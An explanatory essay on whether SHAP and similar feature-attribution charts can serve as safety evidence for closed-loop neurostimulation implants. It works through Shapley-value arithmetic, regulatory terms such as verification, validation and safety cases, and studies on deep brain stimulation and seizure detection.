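# Can SHAP and other feature-attribution explanations count as evidence that a clinical machine-learning device is safe?

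## What does SHAP compute, and what counts as evidence of safety?

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed the best-known of these methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP calculates the scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Medical researchers use it to see which patient data drive a prediction, and some authors also treat its results as evidence that a medical device is safe.

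Suppose a developer has built an implant for epilepsy. Electrodes record electrical activity in the brain, and a small program monitors the recording for signs of a seizure. When the program finds them, the implant sends a pulse of current to stop the seizure, without a doctor's approval. Engineers call this a closed-loop device because it adjusts its own treatment in response to a body signal. The developer shows a hospital's safety board a bar chart made with SHAP. The tallest bars belong to two measurements that neurologists associate with seizures, and the bars for irrelevant quantities are close to zero. The developer argues that the device detects seizures for the right reasons and is therefore safe to implant.

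The chart shows the result of a calculation about a program. To judge how far it supports that conclusion about what will happen to patients, readers need to know something about the calculation and about what safety engineers accept as evidence.

### The classifier and its explanation

The program in the implant is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, here "seizure" and "no seizure". Other software first condenses each second or so of the raw recording into a few dozen numbers, called features. One feature, line length, is the total up-and-down travel of the signal trace, which grows when the trace gets larger or faster. Another, gamma power, is the strength of the signal's fast components, above roughly 30 cycles per second. The classifier uses the features to compute an alarm score between 0 and 1, and the implant stimulates when the score passes a threshold.

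An algorithm, not a person, derives the rule that leads from features to score. It learns the rule from training data, here old recordings in which neurologists have marked the seizures, by adjusting the model until its scores agree with the marks. The finished model may combine hundreds of decision trees, or it may be a neural network with many thousands of adjustable numbers, and no engineer can simply read off what it does. SHAP therefore provides a post-hoc explanation, which is computed from outside the trained model without changing it.

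A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the one that made the implant fire at 3:10 last night. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. SHAP scores are local, and the developer's bar chart is a global explanation made by averaging many of them.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how a group of players should divide a payoff they earned together. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The calculation requires an estimate of what the model would output given only some of the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, call the rule that supplies these estimates the value function. A trained classifier usually cannot run with missing inputs, so the value function averages the model's output over stand-in values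 for the missing features, and the choice of stand-ins affects every feature's score.

Suppose that for one second of recording the alarm score is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.40 with line length alone, 0.20 with gamma power alone, and 0.90 with both. The 0.10 is the baseline, the score to expect before looking at that second. The two features together raise the score by 0.80, and we need to divide that rise between them. One way is to add the features one at a time and credit each with the rise it brings, but the credit then depends on the order in which they are added.

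| Order of adding | Credit to line length | Credit to gamma power |
|---|---|---|
| Line length first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Gamma power first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average of both orders | 0.50 | 0.30 |

There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's rule averages each feature's contribution over both. Line length gets 0.50 and gamma power gets 0.30, which add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

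For any number of features the rule is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $N$ is the full set of $d$ features. The sum runs over every subset $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty set. The value function $v(S)$ is the expected output when the model has only the features in $S$, so the bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights this change by the probability that, if the features are added in random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. There are $d!$ possible orders, where the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). In $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of them, the members of $S$ come first, then feature $i$, then the rest. With two features, both weights are 1/2, as in the table.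 With three, the empty set and the pair of other features each get 1/3, and each single other feature gets 1/6.

This rule has four desirable properties. The scores add up to the output minus the baseline, which Sarpong and Commey list as efficiency. Two features get the same score if adding either one to any subset raises the value function by the same amount (symmetry). A feature that never changes the value function gets a score of zero (the null player property). The scores are also linear, so if a detector's output is the average of two simpler detectors' outputs, its scores are the averages of theirs.

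Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties, and the example shows why. The rise of 0.80 splits into 0.30 that appears whenever line length is present, 0.10 that appears whenever gamma power is present, and 0.40 that appears only when both are. Gamma power is a null player in the 0.30, so all of it goes to line length. Likewise, the 0.10 goes to gamma power. The two features are interchangeable in the 0.40, so symmetry and efficiency require that each get 0.20. Linearity lets us add each feature's shares, which gives 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 for line length and 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 for gamma power. Every value function splits into parts like these, so the four properties always determine a single answer.

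Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from slightly different requirements. The most interesting is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score must not fall. They showed that any additive method that departs from Shapley values violates either consistency or the requirement that the scores sum to the output.

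The proof establishes only how to divide the figures once someone has supplied them, not where they come from. The scores also contain less information than the figures. A second detector could start from the same 0.10, reach 0.60 on line length alone and 0.40 on gamma power alone, and end at the same 0.90. Its scores would again be 0.50 for line length and 0.30 for gamma power. With the alarm threshold at 0.50, line length alone would trigger the second detector's alarm but not the first's, yet the two detectors would have identical charts.

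### How software avoids the full calculation

Two features have four subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. An implant that measures eight frequency bands at each of four electrode contacts has 32 features and more than four billion subsets. Exact calculation requires a value for every subset, and each value is usually an average over many runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, or roughly a million subsets. The simplest alternative is to draw some of the possible orders of the features at random and average the credits over those. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

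KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. The software picks subsets of the features and obtains the model's expected output for each. It then fits one score per feature so that the baseline plus the scores of the features present comes as close as possible to those outputs. Subsets that contain very few features or nearly all of them get the most weight. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must reproduce those two outputs exactly.

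In the example, the fit must start at 0.10 and end at 0.90, so the two scores must sum to 0.80. Taken alone, the features would score 0.30 and 0.10, which sum to only 0.40. The two remaining subsets have equal weight, so the best fit splits the missing 0.40 evenly and gives scores of 0.50 and 0.30, which are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the exact Shapley values whenever it includes all subsets. In practice, it includes only a small sample of them, so the scores are estimates with their own error, which bar charts seldom show. KernelSHAP's advantage is that it needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier.

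TreeSHAP is less general but computes exact values. It applies only to models built from decision trees, in which each tree sends an input down a series of yes-or-no branches to a leaf that holds a number. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that descends each tree once and tracks, at every branch, what proportion of all possible subsets would go each way, instead of running through the subsets one by one. The work grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that product is about 230,000, compared with four billion subsets for the 32-feature implant. "Exact" refers only to the arithmetic, because TreeSHAP comes in two versions that fill in missing features differently and, as Sarpong and Commey point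 out, give different scores whenever features are correlated.

### Other attribution methods

Medical papers also use several methods other than SHAP. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes LIME as fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input. When the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the scores. Integrated Gradients adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the total by the change in that feature's value. A saliency map colours each part of an image or signal by its influence on the output, often measured by how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change there.

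These methods can rank features differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues across six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation between them.) This disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things about the model. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that a ranking means little unless its author reports them. A developer who can choose the method after seeing the results therefore has some control over which explanation the safety board sees.

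### What a global bar chart averages away

To make a global chart, the developer computes SHAP scores for every second in a set of recordings, drops the minus signs, and averages the scores for each feature. The length of each bar is that feature's mean absolute score. If the minus signs were kept, a feature that pushes the alarm up as often as it pushes it down would average out to zero, even if it pushes often.

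This ranking can be useful. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used it to improve a model that predicts falls, working with the records of 245,614 patients in south-east Scotland. They computed SHAP scores for an exploratory model and used the mean absolute scores to decide which of 58 features to drop from a simpler statistical model. Dropping 22 features barely changed how well the simpler model ranked patients by risk. Its C-index (the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order) changed by 0.001. So low scores did identify features that the model could do without, at least for performance over the whole population.

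The same researchers warn, however, that averaging over the whole population can hide risk factors that matter only within particular subgroups. They computed the scores separately for a low-risk and a high-risk group, then split the groups further. This showed patterns that a single bar per feature would have hidden. Age lowered the predicted risk for patients below a certain age and raised it for those above. Among the low-risk patients, the scores for antipsychotic drugs and for a past stroke differed between those under and over 65, and pointed in opposite directions.

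For the implant, the rare cases are more worrying than the mixed ones. If a feature has a score of 0.60 in one second out of every hundred and zero in the rest, its mean absolute score is 0.006, and its bar would be almost invisible at the bottom of the chart. Yet in that one second it may be the only reason the implant fires. A device that examines its patient every second goes through 864 such seconds a day. A mean score is useful for learning what a model usually relies on, but it can hide the rare events that safety engineers spend much of their time on.

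### Hazard, verification, validation and the safety case

The developer's conclusion uses the word "safe", and medical device regulators have established terms for specifying what that means. Many of these terms come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its documents offer shared terms and principles that each country can adopt, but they are not law.

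A hazard is a situation that could harm a patient. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) defines risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Software rarely injures anyone directly, so most of its hazards involve information that is wrong, late or missing. A doctor who reads the output has a chance to notice the problem. IMDRF draws attention to autonomous devices, where the output leads to an action without any user stepping in, and gives the example of software that controls the delivery of a substance to a patient. The epilepsy implant is also autonomous, but it delivers current instead of a drug. It stimulates the patient unnecessarily after a false alarm and gives no treatment when it misses a seizure.

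IMDRF advises that, because experts have no agreed way to estimate the probability of a software failure, it can help to set that probability to 1. The analyst then assumes that the classifier will err and estimates the risk from other factors, such as the severity of the resulting harm. A SHAP chart might persuade someone that the classifier errs less often than they had feared, but it adds very little to an analysis that already assumes an error. More useful facts would include the limit on the device's electrical current or whether the patient can switch the device off.

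Verification and validation are the two main ways of producing evidence. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) quotes IMDRF's definitions of both. Verification is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product meets its specified requirements, while validation is the same kind of confirmation that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Suppose the specification requires the implant to flag 95% of the seizures in a certain archive of recordings within five seconds. A test on the archive can verify that. But if the recordings are only of adults lying in hospital beds, and the device is for people who walk, chew and sleep at home, the test provides almost no evidence that the device meets the requirements of its intended use.

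Jia and colleagues observe that nobody can fully specify in advance what a machine-learning model ought to learn from its training data, so there is less to verify the model against. They think explanations can help here. If an attribution method shows that predictions rest on valid clinical factors, clinicians can judge the learnt model directly, even without a written requirement for each thing it has learnt. This argument is reasonable, and probably the best one available to the developer with the bar chart.

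IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) divides the clinical evaluation of software with a medical purpose further, into three parts. The manufacturer has to establish a valid clinical association, meaning that accepted science supports the link between the software's output and the patient's condition. Analytical validation then confirms that the software turns its input data into accurate and repeatable output. Clinical validation tests whether using that output achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients in actual care.

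A later draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), separates the model from the device that contains it. A manufacturer can test the model on outside data to see whether its performance carries over to new settings. Clinical evaluation has to cover the entire device, its users and the way they work. In the draft's example of automated insulin delivery, a model predicts blood glucose and another function of the device decides the dose. An evaluation may then focus on whether the patient's outcomes improve, which depends on much more than the accuracy of the prediction. The implant's effect on the patient likewise depends on the electrodes, the stimulator and the brain's response to the current, as well as the alarm score.

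A safety case brings all of this evidence together. Jia and colleagues define it as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use. The evidence normally includes hazard and risk analysis and the results of verification and validation. They hold that explanations can also be part of this evidence, and they tried this with a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations have a valuable role but are "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

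### Three claims inside one chart

If a SHAP chart can be one item of evidence among several, it matters which claim it supports. The developer treats three claims as one: that the explanation is faithful to the model, that the model relies on sound signals, and that the device is safe in use. Any of these can be true while another is false, and they need different tests.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It involves only the chart and the model, so engineers can investigate it without a patient. They can check whether the sampling error is small or whether the stand-in values for missing features make sense. The safety board cannot check these things by looking at the bars. It can judge plausibility, which is the degree to which an explanation looks right to an expert. Plausibility does not establish faithfulness, because an unfaithful chart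 may look excellent and a faithful chart ought to look wrong if the model is bad.

Whether the model relies on sound signals is a medical question. Suppose the chart is perfectly faithful and gamma power does drive the alarm. Jaw muscles also produce fast electrical activity, and if some of it reaches the electrodes, the feature labeled "gamma power" may partly measure chewing. SHAP would report the feature's influence correctly in either case, because the calculation uses the feature's values and the model's outputs, with no information about where those values came from. IMDRF's 2026 draft describes explainability as covering both how decisions are made and why they are appropriate in the clinical context. SHAP scores address how decisions are made, but evidence that they are appropriate has to come from physiology and from data collected elsewhere. The draft allows that where the science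 behind a feature is incomplete, extra validation on a wide variety of datasets may make up for it.

The claim that the device is safe in use covers more than the chart and the model. Jia and colleagues draw safety as a hexagon whose corners are explainability, performance, data management, robustness, the interface between human and machine, and safety controls outside the model. A weakness at any of the other corners can harm a patient even if the explanation is good. As an example of poor robustness, Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, describe a system that learns to recognise a person's activities from two motion sensors and whose accuracy can fall drastically when one drops out. An implant with a broken electrode wire would be in a similar position. SHAP scores from recordings in which every wire worked describe the model under those conditions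 and don't show the board what happens after a break.

Conversely, a well-run trial in which patients with the implant had fewer seizures and few unwanted stimulations would support the claim of safety for patients like those in the trial, even if nobody had computed a SHAP score for the classifier.

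## How are SHAP and similar methods used in clinical neurotechnology?

Clinical neurotechnology means devices that record from or stimulate the nervous system to treat patients. Researchers use SHAP and similar methods to look for brain signals that track a disease, choose which electrodes a detector needs, explain each decision a device makes, and help clinicians program implants. Nearly all of this work involves experimental classifiers. The best-known closed-loop implants on the market follow rules that a clinician can read, so it is less clear what SHAP would add.

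### How often researchers explain their models

*Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026) reviews studies of closed-loop medical devices that use machine learning or another complex algorithm. A search of five databases in January 2025 found 161 studies, of which 14 (about 9%) used an explanation method. Six of the 14 reported feature importance, a general name for a ranking of a model's inputs, and four used SHAP. Two used what the review calls feature relevance. One used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that most affect a neural network's output, and one used generative causal explanation.

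Two of the SHAP studies were about obsessive-compulsive disorder, one was about tinnitus and one was about a retinal implant. Of the 161 studies, 28 were about epilepsy, but none of the 14 were. This is surprising because writers on explainable devices often use a seizure detector as their example.

The 9% is a rough figure. It is too high in that one of the "feature relevance" entries is an algorithm for selecting features, which the reviewers themselves do not regard as a standard explanation method. But it also makes the field look more opaque than it is, because 30 of the 161 studies used linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted inputs, and a reader can inspect the weights directly. The search also missed relevant work, including two SHAP studies described below, on Parkinson's disease and on seizure detection. The reviewers excluded algorithms that only compare a signal with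 a threshold, although some implants now in clinical use work this way.

### Finding signals that track a disease

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease needs better biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of its response to treatment. A surgeon places electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in controlling movement, and a stimulator sends pulses through them. Movement usually improves, but up to half of patients report no meaningful gain in quality of life.

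Ferrea, Negahbani and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning explains response variability of deep brain stimulation on Parkinson’s disease*, studied why 63 patients responded differently to the treatment. The patients filled in a 39-item questionnaire before surgery and, on average, about 20 months after it. Higher scores mean a heavier burden. Thirty-four patients improved, 27 got worse and two stayed the same. The researchers trained XGBoost, a model that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, to predict the change in score from 20 features. These included age, medication, electrode position and the strength of several brain rhythms recorded during surgery. They trained the model on 62 patients, predicted the outcome of the remaining one, and repeated this for every patient.

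The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. After Ferrea and colleagues ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP score and dropped the lowest eight, the correlation rose to 0.55. The two highest-ranked features were the questionnaire score before surgery and the strength of the upper beta rhythm (21 to 35 cycles per second) in the left subthalamic nucleus. Patients with a heavier burden before surgery or a stronger rhythm tended to improve more.

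The researchers did not stop at the ranking. They removed features one at a time, retrained the model and measured its predictions again.

| Change to the 12-feature model | Correlation with actual outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Questionnaire score removed | 0.36 |
| Left upper beta rhythm removed | 0.37 |
| Left upper beta rhythm replaced by a score for motor symptoms | 0.37 |
| Age removed | 0.50 |
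| Reduction in medication removed | 0.52 |

These results are better evidence than the SHAP chart that the beta rhythm matters, because they measure how well the model predicts rather than how much each input contributes to its predictions. The replacement test is the most informative because, if the rhythm were only a proxy for the severity of a patient's motor symptoms, the model should have predicted about as well with the motor score in its place, and it did not.

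Ferrea and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They appear to have chosen which features to drop using SHAP scores from the whole group, so each "left-out" patient had already influenced the choice, and 0.55 may overstate how well the model predicts. The importance of the questionnaire score is also partly built in, because the outcome is a change from that same score. A patient who happened to fill in the form on a bad day will tend to score better next time with or without a stimulator.

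They also turned the SHAP scores into cut-offs. For example, a questionnaire score above 31.5 points and an age under 71.5 years each counted toward a prediction of improvement. Each cut-off was the feature value that best separated positive SHAP scores from negative ones. It marks where the feature's contribution to the model's prediction changes sign, which need not be where patients start to benefit. A surgeon who selected patients using the 31.5 cut-off would be relying on a property of the model that nobody has tested as a clinical rule.

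A later study, *Age, emotional burden and deep brain stimulation electrode location shape Parkinson’s disease*, addressed much the same question with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It covered 49 patients who improved and 42 who got worse. The model was right for 70% of the test set, but that set held only about nine people, a tenth of the data. Age, emotional burden before surgery and the front-to-back position of the right electrode had the most influence. In Ferrea and colleagues' model, depth was the only electrode coordinate that mattered.

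In all the studies, younger patients and those who start out worse tend to gain more. The results differ partly because the later model's features did not include brain recordings, and SHAP can rank only the features a model has. But a surgical team deciding where to put the electrodes would still reach a different answer from each study.

Research on depression shows more clearly how to test a signal that an explanation method has found. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023), Alagapan, Choi and colleagues treated ten adults with treatment-resistant depression. They stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a brain region involved in mood, with a device that could also record local field potentials, the summed electrical activity of the tissue around an electrode. Recordings from six patients were available for analysis, and the researchers trained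 a classifier to distinguish those made during illness from those made after recovery.

To find out what the classifier had learned, the researchers used generative causal explanation instead of SHAP. This method learns a few patterns of variation in the recordings, then identifies the one that most changes the classifier's output. The resulting explanation describes a joint change across many frequencies, whereas SHAP would have scored each frequency band separately.

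A classifier trained this way could easily learn something other than mood, because early and late recordings differ in many other ways. For example, tissue heals around the electrodes and clinicians adjust the current. So the team compared the signal with evidence that the classifier had never used. *Peeking Inside Black Boxes* (2022), the abstract of a lecture on the project, reports that the signal corresponded to each patient's own course of recovery, changes in facial expression, and the condition of the brain's white matter. Alagapan and colleagues also found that the signal was distinct from the brief effects of stimulation and responded to adjustments in treatment.

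The explanation method identified a candidate signal, and the comparisons provided evidence for it. However, six patients is a very small sample, and the US National Institutes of Health, which supported the work, describes the study as small in *Researchers discover biomarker for tracking depression recovery* (2023).

An earlier study, *Intraoperative neural signals predict rapid antidepressant effects of deep brain stimulation*, followed a similar sequence with eight patients. The researchers trained a classifier to separate recordings made before and after the first stimulation in the operating room. They ranked three frequency bands by their importance to the classifier, then tested whether the bands predicted how much each patient's depression eased over the following week.

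### Choosing electrodes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. A hospital can use 19 or more, but someone wearing a seizure detector at home would prefer fewer, such as five. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Obtain Efficient Seizure-Detection Models*, Vieira, Guedes and colleagues (2023) used SHAP to decide which electrodes to keep.

The study used a public dataset of six patients, with more than seven hours of seizures and a similar amount of recording between seizures. The recordings were cut into one-second windows, 7,011 for training and 779 for testing. The models took 247 inputs per window, made up of 13 features from each of 19 channels, such as the variance of the signal and the number of times it crosses zero. XGBoost performed best of the seven kinds of model tested and classified 97.43% of the test windows correctly.

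The reduction took two rounds. In the first, the researchers listed the 20 inputs with the highest SHAP scores and trained 20 new models, adding one input at a time. Eleven inputs from six channels were enough for 95.63% accuracy. They then took the five channels and four features that appeared most often in the list, combined them into 20 new inputs, and repeated the procedure. Six inputs from five channels gave 95.93% accuracy.

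Using fewer inputs is helpful in a wearable device, but although accuracy dropped only slightly, errors rose by more than half, from 20 of the 779 test windows with the full model to about 32 with the six-input model. Vieira and colleagues also applied SHAP to the test data when they chose the inputs, then reported accuracy on the same data, which makes the smaller models look somewhat better than they would on new recordings. The paper reports no test on patients outside the original six. The researchers acknowledge that the selected channels may be specific to these patients and recommend checking them on other datasets.

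The list of 20 inputs includes both "activity" and "energy" for three of the channels. Activity is the variance of the signal and energy is its mean square, so the two are almost equal when the signal averages close to zero. SHAP divides the credit between such near-duplicates, so each can look less important than the quantity they share. Vieira and colleagues warn that SHAP assumes independent features, which is a poor assumption for signals from adjacent electrodes on the same scalp.

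As one check against medical knowledge, the paper reports that the selected channels lie near the places where the patients' seizures begin, and it presents this as a sign that the method chooses sensible locations. But the dataset's list of those places includes about ten specific sites, the right temporal region, the whole left hemisphere and one "diffuse onset", so almost any five electrodes would match something on it. A more demanding test would compare the channels selected for one patient with that patient's own seizure focus.

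Even this check requires knowing where the channels are. In *A multi-dimensional CNN-Bi-GRU for IoT-based brain–computer interface*, Paneru (2026) trained a seizure detector on a dataset with the same numbers of training and test windows, and reports in the abstract that "Channel 5" contributes most to the predictions. A neurologist can't use that result without knowing which electrode Channel 5 is.

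### Attaching an explanation to every decision

The designers in these studies used SHAP themselves, and a finished device would not need to compute it. *CLSP-REQA* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes making SHAP part of the device's output. Its system tries to predict seizures from EEG up to 30 minutes ahead, so that a stimulator could act before one starts. Every ten seconds, the system is supposed to output a seizure probability $p$, a signal quality score $q$, a confidence score $c$, and SHAP scores for the EEG channels.

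The confidence score decides what happens. At 0.8 or above the system recommends immediate intervention, from 0.6 to 0.8 it issues an alert, and below 0.6 it goes on monitoring. The system calculates $c$ from the other two numbers:

$$c = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } q > 0.8 \\ p\,q^{1.5} & \text{if } 0.5 < q \le 0.8 \\ \min(pq,\ 0.3) & \text{if } q \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A loose electrode or a tense muscle should lower $q$, and the formula then limits the device's action. The researchers tested the effect on $q$ by adding six kinds of artificial interference to clean recordings, and $q$ fell as each kind got stronger.

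Chen and colleagues also tested the predictions more strictly than is usual in this field, by training and testing on different patients. On recordings from 23 young patients, the system's AUC was 0.74. (This is the probability that it ranks a random window from before a seizure above a random seizure-free one, so 0.5 would be guessing.) With a cut-off of 0.5 on $c$, it caught 69% of the pre-seizure windows and correctly classified 65% of the seizure-free ones. At 360 windows an hour, about 126 would exceed that cut-off in an hour with no seizure coming. Fewer would reach the 0.6 needed for an alert, but the system is still far from accurate enough to stimulate a brain unsupervised. They call the study a feasibility demonstration and say that prospective trials have to come next.

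The paper gives much less attention to the explanations. It specifies SHAP scores for every decision but displays none. It does include a chart of channel importance for one patient, which the researchers made by setting one channel at a time to zero and recording how far the seizure probability fell. This method, called occlusion, is reasonable, but it may rank the channels differently from SHAP.

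The timing figures also leave out SHAP, covering only the quality score, the prediction and the confidence formula. One pass through the system takes about 48 milliseconds on a low-power processor, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence that it can run in real time. SHAP needs many passes for each decision. Sixteen channels have 65,536 possible subsets, and the processor could run the model only about 210 times in sequence before the next window arrived. Sampling, batching or an approximation designed for neural networks might make SHAP fast enough, but the paper doesn't show that any of them would.

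The confidence formula, by contrast, can be checked by hand. When $q$ is 0.8, $c$ cannot exceed $0.8^{1.5}$, or about 0.72, so the system can recommend immediate intervention only when $q$ is above 0.8, however certain the prediction is. In Chen and colleagues' example, $q$ stays near 0.5 as the seizure approaches, which limits $c$ to about 0.35. They write that sustained predictions can still trigger an intervention in this case, but under their formula the system would not even issue an alert. SHAP scores for the channels would not have revealed this problem, because they explain the prediction and the problem is in the rule applied afterward.

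### Supporting the clinician who programs the device

After surgery, a clinician adjusts the implant at regular visits, choosing which contacts deliver current, how much and how often. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, argue that explanations should serve this work. They write that most clinicians want to know which signals a recommendation rests on and what it is likely to do for the patient, rather than a full account of the algorithm. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) documented this preference in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*.

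The NeuroXplain proposal would add a dashboard to the Summit RC+S, an investigational Medtronic implant. The dashboard would show the clinician timestamped brain signals, the patient's activity, the current settings and the features behind each recommendation. It would also show the expected benefit, possible side effects and supporting clinical evidence. Recommendations would take effect only after the clinician approved them at a programming visit.

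The clinician could label each recommendation "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and the system would store every disagreement with the data behind it. This record may be the most valuable part of the design for safety, because engineers could use it to find where the algorithm and the experts disagree. However, the designers also want to retrain the system on these labels, which could teach it to make recommendations that clinicians find more plausible but that are no better for patients.

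NeuroXplain is an untested design. The published dashboard contains dummy data, and the paper reports no trial in which clinicians used it.

The choice of device is also revealing. The detector in the RC+S takes up to eight features, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For a weighted sum, and with average values standing in for missing features, the SHAP score of each feature has a simple form:

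$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the current value and $\bar{x}_i$ the average value. If beta power has a weight of 2 and is now 1.5 units above its average, its score is 3. The scores put all eight features on one scale, which makes them a convenient way to show a clinician why the detector fired at a particular moment. But anyone who knows the weights and averages can work out the scores by hand. The clinician's harder questions, such as whether a new setting will help, are not about the detector's arithmetic.

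### How marketed implants decide when to stimulate

Most stimulators in clinical use still run at fixed settings that a clinician chooses. But closed-loop systems are already treating epilepsy and movement disorders, according to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a survey of the field by Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025). Prominent examples are NeuroPace's RNS System for epilepsy and Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

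The RNS System records from electrodes that a surgeon has placed at or near the source of the seizures. The clinician builds a detector from three simple measurements: line length (which the imaginary epilepsy implant also used), the area between the trace and its zero line, and a count of waves that are large enough and of the right duration. The count picks out rhythms in a chosen frequency range.

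The implant tracks line length and area with two running averages each, one over a short recent window and one over a longer period. The detector fires when the short-term average differs from the long-term one by more than a threshold the clinician sets. The clinician can also combine two detectors so that the implant responds only when both fire, or when either does. After a detection, the implant sends a short burst of current, checks the signal again, and can repeat this up to five times in one episode. It stores samples of the recordings between visits, and the clinician uses them to adjust the detector's sensitivity.

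Medtronic's system uses a single measurement, the power of the local field potential in a narrow frequency band. The implant records the potential in the treated area, and the clinician selects the band for the patient, usually within the alpha and beta range. In the version with two thresholds, the stimulator gradually raises the current while the power is above the upper threshold, lowers it while the power is below the lower one, and holds it steady in between. A version with one threshold switches more quickly between a higher and a lower current. In both, the clinician sets limits on the current. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this function in February 2025.

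SHAP would add almost nothing to an account of these rules. In Medtronic's system, signal power is the only feature, so SHAP always attributes the whole output to it. With two detectors in the RNS System, SHAP can even lose information, such as the fact that both must fire. Suppose the implant responds only when a line-length detector and an area detector both fire, and both do. Starting from a baseline where neither fires, whichever detector is added second produces the whole response, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 0.5.

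If the clinician instead sets the implant to respond when either detector fires, whichever detector is added first in the SHAP calculation accounts for the whole response, so the scores are again 0.5 each. The two settings could behave very differently in a patient who chews a lot, and the clinician can tell them apart at a glance on the programming screen.

A rule can be easy to understand and still detect seizures poorly. Line length increases during a seizure, but it also increases with some kinds of interference, and reading the rule doesn't show how often that happens in a given patient. The stored recordings can help answer that question, as can clinical trials of the implants, which measure patient outcomes. SHAP is more useful when a learned model with dozens of interacting features controls the current.

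Such models were still mainly a research topic when Lampert and colleagues published their survey in December 2025. They describe growing interest in algorithms that recalibrate themselves as a patient's brain signals change, particularly for implanted brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into speech or movement. No such implant had regulatory approval as a treatment at the time. Of the 161 studies in the 9% review, 71 concerned brain-computer interfaces, implanted or not, so much of the literature on explaining neurotechnology was about a type of device that doctors could not yet prescribe as an implant.

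### Why an explanation comes too late to stop a pulse

A closed-loop implant stimulates within moments of a detection because it has to act before the seizure progresses. An RNS implant may do this hundreds of times a day, mostly without the patient noticing. CLSP-REQA would produce 8,640 sets of SHAP scores a day. No clinician could read a set before the device acted, and hardly anyone would read them all afterwards. Schopp and colleagues' dashboard avoids this problem by explaining a slower decision, the choice of settings at a visit, which a person has time to reject.

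This also weakens one common explanation for the 9% figure, which is that implants have limited battery, memory and computing power. Schopp and colleagues name these limits as a barrier to explanation methods in their review, but they matter only if the implant has to calculate the explanation itself, which is seldom necessary. Ferrea and colleagues and Vieira and colleagues ran SHAP on stored data, without an implant, and a manufacturer could do the same while designing a detector.

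Reviewing alarms later requires the device to store only a little more data. Suppose a patient with the imaginary epilepsy implant complains of unnecessary stimulation at dinner. If the implant has saved its 32 feature values for each alarm, an engineer can recompute the SHAP scores on an ordinary computer and check whether gamma power contributed heavily to the mealtime alarms. If it did, the engineer would have a reason to investigate chewing. A thousand alarms a day would produce 32,000 numbers, much less data than the raw recordings. The engineer would also need the exact version of the model that was running and the same baseline data.

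Such a review could improve the detector later, but the patient has already had the stimulation. Protection at the moment of the decision has to come from parts of the device that act without human review, such as the limits on current in Medtronic's system or the rule in CLSP-REQA that caps confidence at 0.3 when the signal is poor.

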